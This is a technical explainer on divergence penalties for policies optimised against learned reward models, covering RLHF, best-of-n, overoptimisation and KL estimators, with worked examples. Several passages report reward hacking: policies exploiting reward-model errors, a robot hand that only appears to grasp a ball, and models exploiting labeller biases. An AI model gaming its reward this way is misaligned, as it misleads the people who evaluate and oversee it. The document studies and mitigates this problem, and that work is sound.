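# Divergence penalties on an optimiser of a learned surrogate, and the trade-off between caution and performance

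## What is being maximised, and what does the penalty measure?

In machine learning, a divergence penalty is a term in an objective function that grows as a system's output distribution moves away from some starting distribution. Engineers use it when they cannot optimise their goal directly and must optimise a learned estimate of it. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning raw language models into assistants. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The second model is reliable only near the examples it learned from. The penalty discourages the language model from producing answers far from those examples, even though some of them may be better.

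For example, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, began with a language model trained to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. They collected summaries from this model and other sources, paid labellers to pick the better of two, and trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write summaries that got higher scores from the reward model.

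The reward model here is the *surrogate*, the learned function that the optimiser maximises. The *true objective* is what the designers wanted, good summaries, and the optimiser has no access to it. A language model is treated here as a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs given an input. The *reference policy* is the one the penalty pulls towards, in this case the model that imitated human summaries. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, experimenters often use a larger "gold" reward model to stand in for the true objective, so that they can track the gold score while the optimiser maximises the surrogate.

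The same structure appears in the design of molecules and proteins. A generator proposes candidates that resemble known compounds, and a predictor fitted to laboratory measurements scores them. The true objective is how well a candidate works once someone makes and tests it, which may take weeks.

The third setting is offline reinforcement learning, which starts from a fixed log of decisions and their consequences, with no chance to try anything new while learning. The surrogate estimates how much reward will follow each action, and the reference is usually the policy that produced the log. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), chatbots learned from recorded conversations, and those penalised for diverging from a pre-trained language model received significantly better human ratings than the baseline methods. The added difficulty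 is that an action changes which situations come next, so a small departure from the log can lead to larger ones.

### The objective, with a price or with a cap

Write π for the policy and π_ref for the reference. The penalised objective is

maximise: (average surrogate score under π) − β × D(π, π_ref)

where D is a divergence, a number that is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The penalty strength β sets how much score a unit of divergence costs, so a larger β means more caution. The budget form drops the price and sets a cap:

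maximise: (average surrogate score under π), subject to D(π, π_ref) ≤ K

Penalising divergence and capping it give the same family of solutions. Suppose the best policy for some β has divergence K. No policy with divergence K or less can score higher on the surrogate, because it would then also score higher on the penalised objective. So that policy is also best under a cap of K. Conversely, for every positive cap there is a β that gives the same solution, because the average score is linear in the policy and the divergences in use are convex. That β is the rate at which the best achievable surrogate score rises as the cap is raised, and it is zero if the cap is too loose to matter.

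The choice between them matters more in practice. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence, raising it by at most 2% per update when the divergence was too high and lowering it when the divergence was too low. The target was 6 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) for a task that rewarded vivid description and 10 for one that rewarded positive sentiment. The policy wrote 24 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, so 6 nats is a quarter of a nat per token. For summaries they kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

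A value of β means little without the scale of the surrogate. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs so that the original model's outputs had an average score of 0 and a variance of 1. On that scale, β = 0.1 subtracts a tenth of a standard deviation from the objective for each nat of divergence. Doubling every score without changing β halves the penalty's weight relative to the surrogate.

### Density ratios and divergences

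The two divergences that matter most here both use the *density ratio*, the probability of an output under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. A ratio of 5 means the policy produces the output five times as often as the reference does. An *f-divergence* applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to the density ratio and averages the result under the reference. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) tabulates the common choices of f. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which equals the average log density ratio under the policy. Setting f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the *chi-squared divergence*, which some papers define with an extra factor of one half.

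Suppose a model has only two possible outputs. The reference gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and optimisation has moved the policy to 0.5 and 0.5.

| | Common output | Rare output |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Policy probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Density ratio | 0.556 | 5 |
| Log density ratio | −0.588 | 1.609 |
| (Density ratio − 1)² | 0.198 | 16 |

Suppose the reference gives two outputs probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy gives each 0.5. The KL divergence averages the log of the ratio of policy to reference probability, weighted by the policy: 0.5 × (−0.588) + 0.5 × 1.609 = 0.51 nats. The chi-squared divergence averages the squared difference between that ratio and 1, weighted by the reference: 0.9 × 0.198 + 0.1 × 16 = 1.78. The output that is rare under the reference contributes 1.6 of the 1.78.

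The chi-squared divergence of 1.78 is exactly one less than the density ratio averaged over the policy's outputs, 0.5 × 0.556 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.78, and this identity always holds. If the surrogate's training data came from the reference, that average measures *coverage*, or how well the data represent what the policy now produces, with a higher number meaning worse coverage. If the rare output had a reference probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the KL divergence would rise to 2.76 nats and the chi-squared divergence to 249, so the choice of divergence matters. If the policy produces anything that the reference never would, both are infinite.

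KL is not symmetric. In the same example, averaging under the reference and inverting the ratio gives 0.37 nats. The usual penalty averages under the policy, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this direction "reverse KL". It is large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference put little. The names vary between sources, however. The tables in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* and *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) label t log t "KL" and −log t "reverse KL", so their "reverse KL" is the opposite of Lambert's when t is the policy's probability divided by the reference's.

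The KL divergence can't be summed over every possible text in practice, so training code samples an output from the policy, computes its log probability under both models, and subtracts β times the difference from the surrogate's score. With β = 0.1, the rare output above would lose 0.16 points and the common one would gain 0.06. The penalty on a single sample can therefore be negative, although the average penalty never is.

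The divergence measures how far probabilities have moved, but not whether the movement did any good or harm. Suppose a policy opens every answer with a greeting the reference used once in a thousand answers, and otherwise writes exactly as before. Every answer now has a density ratio of 1,000, so the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is more than Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a whole change of descriptive style. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes increase KL without affecting any reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

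### Best-of-n

*Best-of-n* optimises against a surrogate without any training. It draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one that the surrogate scores highest. This defines a new policy, and n controls how hard it is optimised, as β does elsewhere. At n = 1 the new policy is the same as the reference policy, and a larger n means harder optimisation.

Its divergence has a simple formula. Let u be the quantile of an output's score among the reference's outputs, so that u = 0.99 means it beats 99% of them. If ties never happen, the density ratio of best-of-n is n × u^(n−1), as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows for continuous scores. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. The winner of n draws has an average log u of −1/n, so the KL divergence is

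log n − (n − 1)/n

The chi-squared divergence follows from the same ratio and comes to (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 29,999 |

KL grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues drew at most 60,000 samples, which gave a KL of only 10 nats. Unlike training, best-of-n also limits how much more likely any output can become. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) proves that no output can become more than n times as likely as it was, with or without ties.

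The KL formula, which Stiennon and colleagues gave in a footnote, is an upper bound, although later literature treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their counterexample to exactness is a fair coin on which the surrogate prefers heads. However many times one flips, the policy can do no more than always return heads, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula also overstates the divergence in the two-outcome model above. If the surrogate prefers the rare output, best-of-7 returns it 52% of the time, and the true divergence is 0.56 nats, while the formula gives 1.09.

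For long texts the error is usually negligible. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no single output has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. A particular paragraph has a tiny probability, so this bound is small. I would distrust the formula for yes-or-no answers, multiple choice, or any prompt to which the model nearly always gives the same reply.

### A fixed reference is not a limit on step size

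Reinforcement learning has a second use for KL divergence, often confused with the first. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limits the divergence between each new policy and the one just before it. The method needs this limit because it estimates the value of a change from the situations the current policy visits, and the estimate is good only for small changes. The theory gave a penalty version that guaranteed improvement at every update, but the recommended penalty was so strong that steps would have been very small, so TRPO uses a cap on the divergence instead.

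Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Ziegler and Stiennon both used, has a similar effect but takes less computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that PPO clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, so moving the ratio outside a narrow band around 1 does not improve the objective. Newer methods also limit how far each update moves the policy. For example, *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) again caps the KL divergence from the latest policy.

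A step limit and a penalty towards a fixed reference guard against different errors. TRPO's experiments included simulated robots and Atari games, where the program computes the reward directly, without a learned reward model, and the step limit was still necessary. The penalty towards a fixed reference addresses errors in a reward that is only an estimate, so it would be needed even if every step were perfect.

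Limiting each update does not limit the policy's total divergence from its starting point, because each new policy becomes the centre of the next region. If a bell curve of fixed width shifts in the same direction at every update, by 0.01 nats each time, it is 100 nats from where it began after 100 updates, since KL grows with the square of the shift. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in language models trained without a reference penalty, where the divergence from the initial policy grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. They set that penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement-learning runs, but PPO's own limit still applied, and they note that it slows drift from the starting point as a side effect. When a paper of this kind reports no KL penalty, something else usually still restrained the policy.

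Two terms add to the confusion. In TRPO and PPO, the "surrogate objective" is a local estimate of the return and is unrelated to a learned reward model. *Trust region* properly means the limit around the latest policy, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, also uses it for the penalty towards the fixed reference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, keeps the two apart by treating the reference penalty as part of the definition of the goal and PPO's clipping as part of the method for reaching it.

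### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than language-model assistants, and its first uses had no learned reward model. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to continue melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make it obey rules of music theory. They kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the trained network's KL divergence from it, an idea they took from a branch of control theory called KL control. They noted that an earlier KL-control method had instead measured divergence from the previous iteration's policy. They worried that, because hand-written rules are incomplete, a network trained on the rules alone would forget what it had learned from real music. They also applied the method to molecules written as strings of characters, with scores for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, and got a higher share of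 valid molecules than the original network produced.

Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty when training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the policy against a reward model fitted to human choices. The penalty was meant to keep outputs varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the tasks about style, the labellers judged only the style, so the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic, a part of the true objective that the labels left out.

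Stiennon and colleagues kept the formula, with their supervised model as the fixed reference, but gave only the first two reasons. Their comparisons included human-written summaries and outputs from later policies, so the data no longer matched the reference exactly, and distance from the reference became a proxy for distance from the data. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 still use a KL penalty towards a reference policy, while many alternatives have appeared in one generation of models and disappeared in the next.

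## Why does an unconstrained optimiser end up where the surrogate is wrong?

Without a penalty, the objective is just the average surrogate score, with no term for how closely outputs resemble the surrogate's training data. Three things push the optimiser towards outputs that the surrogate overrates. First, the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Second, the surrogate's largest errors tend to be on outputs that are rare in its training data, where they barely affect the training loss. Third, optimisation raises the probability of any output that scores well, even if the score is wrong.

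### The highest score is usually too high

Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and someone estimates the value of each with a random error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 too high on average, because choosing the highest introduces a bias. The example is from *The Optimizer's Curse* by Smith and Winkler (2006), and the online article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces it.

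Real options differ in value, so a high score is usually partly deserved. Let X be the true value of an output drawn from the reference policy, and let its surrogate score be s = X + Z, where Z is noise independent of X. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected true value of an output with score s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues prove this formula and show that it also holds approximately when the noise is not normal but stays within a narrow range. The fraction is the slope of an ordinary regression of X on the score, which is their covariance divided by the variance of the score. The covariance equals Var(X) because the noise is independent of X.

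If the noise varies as much as the true value does, each extra point of surrogate score corresponds, on average, to half a point of true value. With both variances equal to 1 and both averages zero, best-of-16 picks an output with an average score of 2.5 and an average true value of 1.25. For best-of-1,000, these averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Going from 16 to 1,000 samples therefore nearly doubles both the overestimate and the true value.

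The slope is never negative, so under these assumptions more optimisation never makes the true value fall. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the gold score did eventually fall, so they concluded that either the noise did not fit these assumptions or another factor was also involved.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, treats this kind of error as one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The paper describes this form as seemingly the easiest to beat, since one can apply Bayes' rule and shrink each score towards the average. If the scores are all equally noisy, shrinking them gives a better forecast but doesn't change their ranking, so the optimiser still picks the same output.

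When some scores are noisier than others, the output with the higher score can have the lower expected true value. Suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.25 for ordinary outputs and 4 for unusual ones. The expected true value is then 0.8 times the score for an ordinary output and 0.2 times the score for an unusual one. The surrogate ranks an unusual output with a score of 3 above an ordinary output with a score of 2, even though their expected true values are 0.6 and 1.6.

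More selection can now do harm. If one output in a hundred is unusual, the expected true value rises to about 2.45 at a score of 3.5 and then falls to 1.3 at a score of 5, because nine in ten outputs with that score are unusual. The effect of selection also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors only weaken the link between the measure and the goal, but that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

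### Large errors on rare outputs cost little in training

Surrogates do have noisier scores for unusual outputs, because of how engineers fit them. Training minimises an average loss over the data, so an error counts in proportion to how often the output occurs there. Consider a prompt with four possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Surrogate score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
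| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.099 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.001 | 6 | −5 |

The surrogate correctly scores A, B and C, which make up 99.9% of what the reference produces, but it overestimates D by 11 points. Under the reference, the average surrogate score is 0.504 and the average true value is 0.493, so comparing the averages would reveal almost no error.

Training on comparisons would do little to reveal the mistake about D either. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference, D appears in about one comparison in 500. The surrogate ranks 99.6% of pairs of different responses correctly. Under the usual training loss, which is based on the assumption that the probability of a labeller preferring one response depends on the difference between the two scores, the mistake raises the expected loss from 0.606 to 0.617 nats per comparison. There is a more than one-in-three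 chance that a data set of 500 comparisons does not contain D, in which case D's score depends entirely on how the surrogate generalises from the other responses.

Now suppose the policy changes and always produces D. The surrogate's mean squared error rises from 0.001 × 11², or 0.121, under the reference to 121 under the new policy. The surrogate has not changed, but D is now 1,000 times as likely, so the error on D counts 1,000 times as much. Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* when a model trained on one distribution of examples is applied to another. *Embedded Agency* compares it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than selection on noise because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

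More data from the reference would eventually correct the score of D, provided the surrogate is flexible enough to represent the true values. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers surrogates that are not. Such a surrogate can't be accurate everywhere, and training makes it most accurate where the data are, so the best fit to the reference's outputs generally differs from the best fit to a later policy's. The paper shows that the standard procedure may not reach the best policy even with unlimited comparisons from the reference and unlimited training.

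They illustrated this with a small example in which an action is a point on a plane and the true reward has many peaks and valleys. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, trained on points near the centre. It ranked pairs of points well at first, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the policy's true reward rose and then fell. They then refitted the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to those that the current policy was more likely to produce. After two of these corrections, the policy was close to optimal.

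The same method improved a summarisation model, but that result is weaker evidence for their explanation. In an ablation test, the share of summaries that a gold reward model preferred to the reference summaries rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and only moving the penalty's reference to a more recent policy produced about two-thirds of that gain. The reweighting was also very mild. They raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They ran this test with a single random seed.

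### What low training error guarantees

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They measure the error in the fitted weights, counting it only to the extent that the compared responses differ in the features concerned. By this measure, the fitted weights converge to the true ones as comparisons accumulate. But for any number of comparisons, there are cases where a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average.

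These results are compatible because the measure gives almost no weight to features on which the compared responses rarely differ. If the data contain little information about a feature, its estimated weight can be badly wrong, and the policy may choose a response whose score depends on that weight. Zhu and colleagues also show that the data in these cases can support a better policy. If the policy penalises poorly represented responses, it falls short of the optimal policy by an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons.

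Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give a limit that applies to any method of choosing a response using only the reference policy and a surrogate. Let ε² be the surrogate's mean squared error under the reference, and let C be the coverage of some good policy that one would like to match, meaning its average density ratio. For any such method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of the good policy by at least

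¼ × √(C × ε²)

With a typical error of 0.1 and a C of 100, the shortfall is at least 0.25. This limit applies to cautious methods too, because a small average error under the reference is compatible with a rare response's high score being either deserved or mistaken. A method will therefore sometimes choose a terrible response if it accepts such responses, or miss the best one if it rejects them.

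Both are worst-case results. They show that a reward model can fit the data well and still lead to a bad policy, but not how often this happens with real reward models.

### Optimisation finds the overestimates

Large errors on rare outputs matter more under optimisation than under random drift, because optimisation favours only the outputs that the surrogate overrates. A policy that drifted away from the reference at random would reach both overrated and underrated outputs, and would rarely settle on a particular bad one. If the surrogate had given D a score of −16 instead of 6, its error would have been just as large, but the optimiser would have avoided D and lost nothing.

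With the scores in the table, the policy that maximises the average surrogate score always returns D. Its surrogate score is 6 and its true value is −5, the worst available. The best response, C, is worth 2, and leaving the reference policy alone would have given 0.493. Best-of-n shows how this happens as the search gets wider, since it returns D whenever D is among the n draws:

| n | Chance of returning D | Average surrogate score | Average true value |
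|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.88 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.38 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.53 | −2.43 |

A moderate search helps a lot because it mostly replaces A and B with C. Once the search is wide enough to find D regularly, the surrogate score keeps rising while the true value falls. This is called overoptimisation. Experiments with real reward models produce curves of the same general shape.

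Gao and colleagues give the example of one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a very small reward model with 12 million parameters. With 10 samples, best-of-n picked "A sponge", which had a surrogate score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a surrogate score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it picked an answer about potholes that had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. Gao and colleagues note that individual questions do not follow the clean trend that appears when they average over many.

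Training can reach an output that the reference would produce only once in a trillion attempts, too rarely for sampling to find, if there is a gradual path to it. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Suppose that longer answers are always better in the reward model's training data, so the model learns to treat length as quality. Training then makes longer answers more common, the policy samples some that are longer still, and the reward model scores those even higher. This continues past the point where extra length helps. In other experiments, they saw policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. In design problems, the optimiser can often follow the surrogate's gradient with respect to the design directly.

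### How accurate are reward models away from their data?

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a reward model on responses from a language model being trained against it. They also trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. They called a response *supported* if, according to this model, every one of its tokens could have occurred in that data, and *unsupported* otherwise. They paired each response with the initial policy's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the reward model and a gold model preferred the same response in each pair.

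The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the pairs with supported responses, about as often as on its ordinary test set. It agreed on 58.10% of the pairs with unsupported responses, compared with 50% for guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew during training, so the policy was moving towards responses where the reward model was least accurate.

That experiment does not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of search. The unsupported responses came from a policy in training to score highly, so they probably include more overrated responses than a random sample of unfamiliar text would. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured the effect of unfamiliarity without any optimisation. They trained reward models on responses from 17 language models and tested them on responses from those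 models and four others. Both tests used new prompts. One reward model's rank correlation with a gold model (Kendall's tau) was 0.705 on responses from the familiar models and 0.587 on responses from the unfamiliar ones.

Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, the fall in tau means that the share of pairs ranked correctly dropped from about 85% to 79%, a loss of 6 percentage points, compared with 18 in the experiment by Dai and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and gold standards, but it fits the idea that a reward model does worse on responses optimised against it than on responses that are merely unfamiliar.

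Hong and colleagues also suggest why scores can become extreme on unfamiliar text. A reward model turns a response into a vector and computes the score from it, so a vector with a larger magnitude can produce a more extreme score. Training widens the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses partly by making their vectors differ more in magnitude, and the magnitudes then fall in a different range on unfamiliar responses. When Hong and colleagues added a term to the training loss that discouraged extreme scores, the reward model agreed better with the gold model on all four of their test sets, including those with unfamiliar responses.

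A surrogate does not always lose accuracy when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a reward equal to a judge model's probability that the answer was correct. The questions had an answer key, so the reward could be checked on all 25,600 answers in a run. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the judge never overrated the policy on average.

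I don't expect this result to hold under much heavier optimisation. The run was short, at a hundred steps, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers used for training, the answers were either all right or all wrong, so those groups gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. But the result does show that a policy can change without immediately leaving the range where its surrogate works.

### Errors in the labels

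Labellers can also misjudge the outputs they rate. Suppose C in the example is really worth −1, but labellers rate it at 2 because it sounds authoritative. C makes up about a tenth of the reference's outputs, so the surrogate has plenty of examples to learn the wrong score from. It will predict the labels accurately, both in training and on a test set labelled by the same people, and more labels of the same kind will reinforce the mistake. The error is present before the policy moves away from the reference, and optimisation increases its effect by making the policy produce C more often.

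*The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses the term "performance illusion" for a result from Wen and colleagues, who trained language models against a reward model fitted to human preferences. The models learned to exploit biases in how people evaluated answers, so people judged the models' performance to be better than it was.

Experiments with gold reward models exclude this problem by design. In every comparison, Gao and colleagues labelled the response with the higher gold score as better, so their labels never disagreed with the true objective. They name this as the main limitation of their study, and mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The density ratio doesn't reveal such errors either, because an output can be common under the reference and still have the wrong label.

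## How does the penalty change the solution?

With no penalty, the best policy in the four-response example always returns D, which the surrogate overrates by 11 points. With a KL penalty, the best policy still returns each of the four responses some of the time, and an exact formula gives the shift in each response's probability.

### Deriving the optimum

Write s(y) for the surrogate score of output y. For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

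Σ π(y) × [s(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where the sum runs over all outputs. Because s(y) equals β log exp(s(y)/β), the score can go inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β))]

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the denominators do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β), gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

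β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that the result was already known in work that treats control as statistical inference. Statisticians call this reweighting *exponential tilting*.

If the reference gives an output zero probability, so does π*, however high its score. This rarely excludes anything in practice, because a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability. For texts that are merely rare, what matters is the ratio between two outputs a and b:

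π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp((s(a) − s(b)) / β)

If a is a million times rarer than b under the reference, the two become equally likely in the solution once a's score is 13.8β higher. The score advantage needed to offset rarity therefore grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. In the example, D is 99 times rarer than C and scores 4 points more, so D becomes more likely than C once β falls below 0.87.

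### The four-response example

Applying the formula to the four responses gives these policies:

| β | A | B | C | D | Average surrogate score | Average true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60% | 30% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 3 | 49% | 34% | 16% | 0.6% | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 43% | 36% | 19% | 1.5% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 24% | 32% | 29% | 16% | 1.84 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
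| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 95% | 5.79 | −4.68 | 6.43 |

A strong penalty helps here because the policy moves from A towards B and C before D becomes common. As β decreases, the true value peaks at about 0.68, near β = 1.8, and then falls quickly, because halving β squares the factor exp(s/β). At β = 1, D's probability relative to A is 403 times its value under the reference, and at β = 0.5 it is about 163,000 times that value.

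On the same example, best-of-16 does much better than the policy with β = 2. It returns D about as often, but it returns C 80% of the time, for a true value of 1.70. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of scores, so it would return D just as often if D scored 2.1 instead of 6. Exponential tilting also depends on the size of the scores, so D's mistaken score of 6, the largest here, makes D more likely than a score of 2.1 would.

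Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.6 nats in this example and a surrogate score of 1.9. The tilted policy with the same divergence scores 2.5, the highest possible at that divergence. But it returns D 28% of the time and has a true value of about −0.6. If D really were worth 6, the tilted policy would be better than best-of-16.

### How fast the score rises

The average surrogate score under π* always rises as the penalty weakens, unless all the scores are equal. To see how fast, write λ for 1/β and differentiate log Z with respect to λ. The first derivative is the average score under π*, and the second is the variance of the score under π*. So

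d(average score) / dλ = variance of the score under π*

In the example, the variance is 0.48 under the reference, 3.8 at β = 1 and 0.9 at β = 0.5. The surrogate score rises fastest while probability is shifting from the other responses to D, so rapid improvement on the surrogate can be a bad sign.

By the same calculation, the true value changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the surrogate score under π*. This covariance starts at 0.42, reaches zero near β = 1.8 and is negative after that. A surrogate can therefore correlate well with the true objective on the reference's outputs but badly on the optimised policy's.

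As λ = 1/β increases, the mean surrogate score rises at a rate equal to its variance, and the divergence rises at λ times that rate. Near any given β, each extra nat of divergence therefore adds about β points to the mean score. If scores under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the penalised solution raises their mean by σ²/β and leaves σ unchanged. The divergence is then σ²/(2β²), and the gain in mean score is σ × √(2 × KL).

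An experiment by Bai and colleagues also found that the average reward during training rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) cite this result in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and say that their theory does not yet explain it. The optimal policies follow exactly this curve when scores are normal, but that is only a partial explanation, since a policy in the middle of training need not be optimal for any β.

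Reward variance also affects how fast training can go. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that when rewards vary little across a policy's outputs, the gradient of the KL-penalised objective is close to zero. Training then barely changes the policy, even if the surrogate ranks those outputs perfectly.

### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference as a prior over outputs and exp(s/β) as the evidence, which acts as a likelihood, so π* is the posterior. Maximising the penalised objective is then variational inference, which approximates a posterior by finding the closest distribution within some family. On this reading, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 is like counting the same evidence twice.

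They use this to argue that the penalty does more than guard against a faulty reward. Without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among texts that tie. This would happen even with a perfect reward, and people usually don't want a language model that always gives the same reply. They also point out that a method that minimises divergence from a target distribution, without maximising any reward, gets comparable results. They conclude that the divergence explains the success of RLHF better than reward maximisation does.

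The Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. For a chatbot that must never swear, the target could give zero probability to every text with a swear word and leave the others in their original proportions. Engineers could then train a model towards this target, or sample from the original model and discard the texts that contain swear words. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their view helps little with choosing settings such as β.

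The formula for the posterior divides every score by the same β, however uncertain the score is. Someone estimating D's true value would discount its score, because the surrogate was trained on so few responses like it. The prior gives D a low probability, but the likelihood does not discount D's score relative to C's.

### How training applies the penalty

For a language model, the normalising constant Z and the KL divergence both have too many terms to compute. Training instead starts the policy at the reference and adjusts it in small steps, using sampled outputs. The log density ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the software can apply the penalty to each token separately.

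Training code adds the penalty either to the reward or to the loss, the quantity that the software minimises by differentiation. PPO, as RLHF normally uses it, subtracts β times the log ratio from the reward, then makes each sampled text more or less likely according to the result. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer method that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other, adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1.

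Three estimators are common, and all come from a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. With ρ for the density ratio π/π_ref of a sampled output, they are:

- k1 = log ρ
- k2 = ½ (log ρ)²
- k3 = log ρ + 1/ρ − 1

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but single samples vary a lot. The extra term in k3 averages to zero as long as the policy can produce everything the reference can. It usually cancels much of the noise, and it keeps k3 from ever being negative. The average of k2 differs slightly from the KL divergence, but k2 is less noisy than k1 when the two policies are close.

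These properties concern the value of the divergence, but training needs its gradient. In the earlier two-outcome model, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats. For a small increase in the log odds of the rare output, it rises at a rate of 0.55, which is the gradient training should use.

| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value (correct: 0.51) | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation of one sample | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
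| Average gradient when placed in the reward (correct: 0.55) | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Average gradient when placed in the loss (correct: 0.55) | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The k3 estimator gives the wrong gradient in both places, even though it is the best choice by the first two rows. The k2 estimator has the wrong average but gives the right gradient in the loss.

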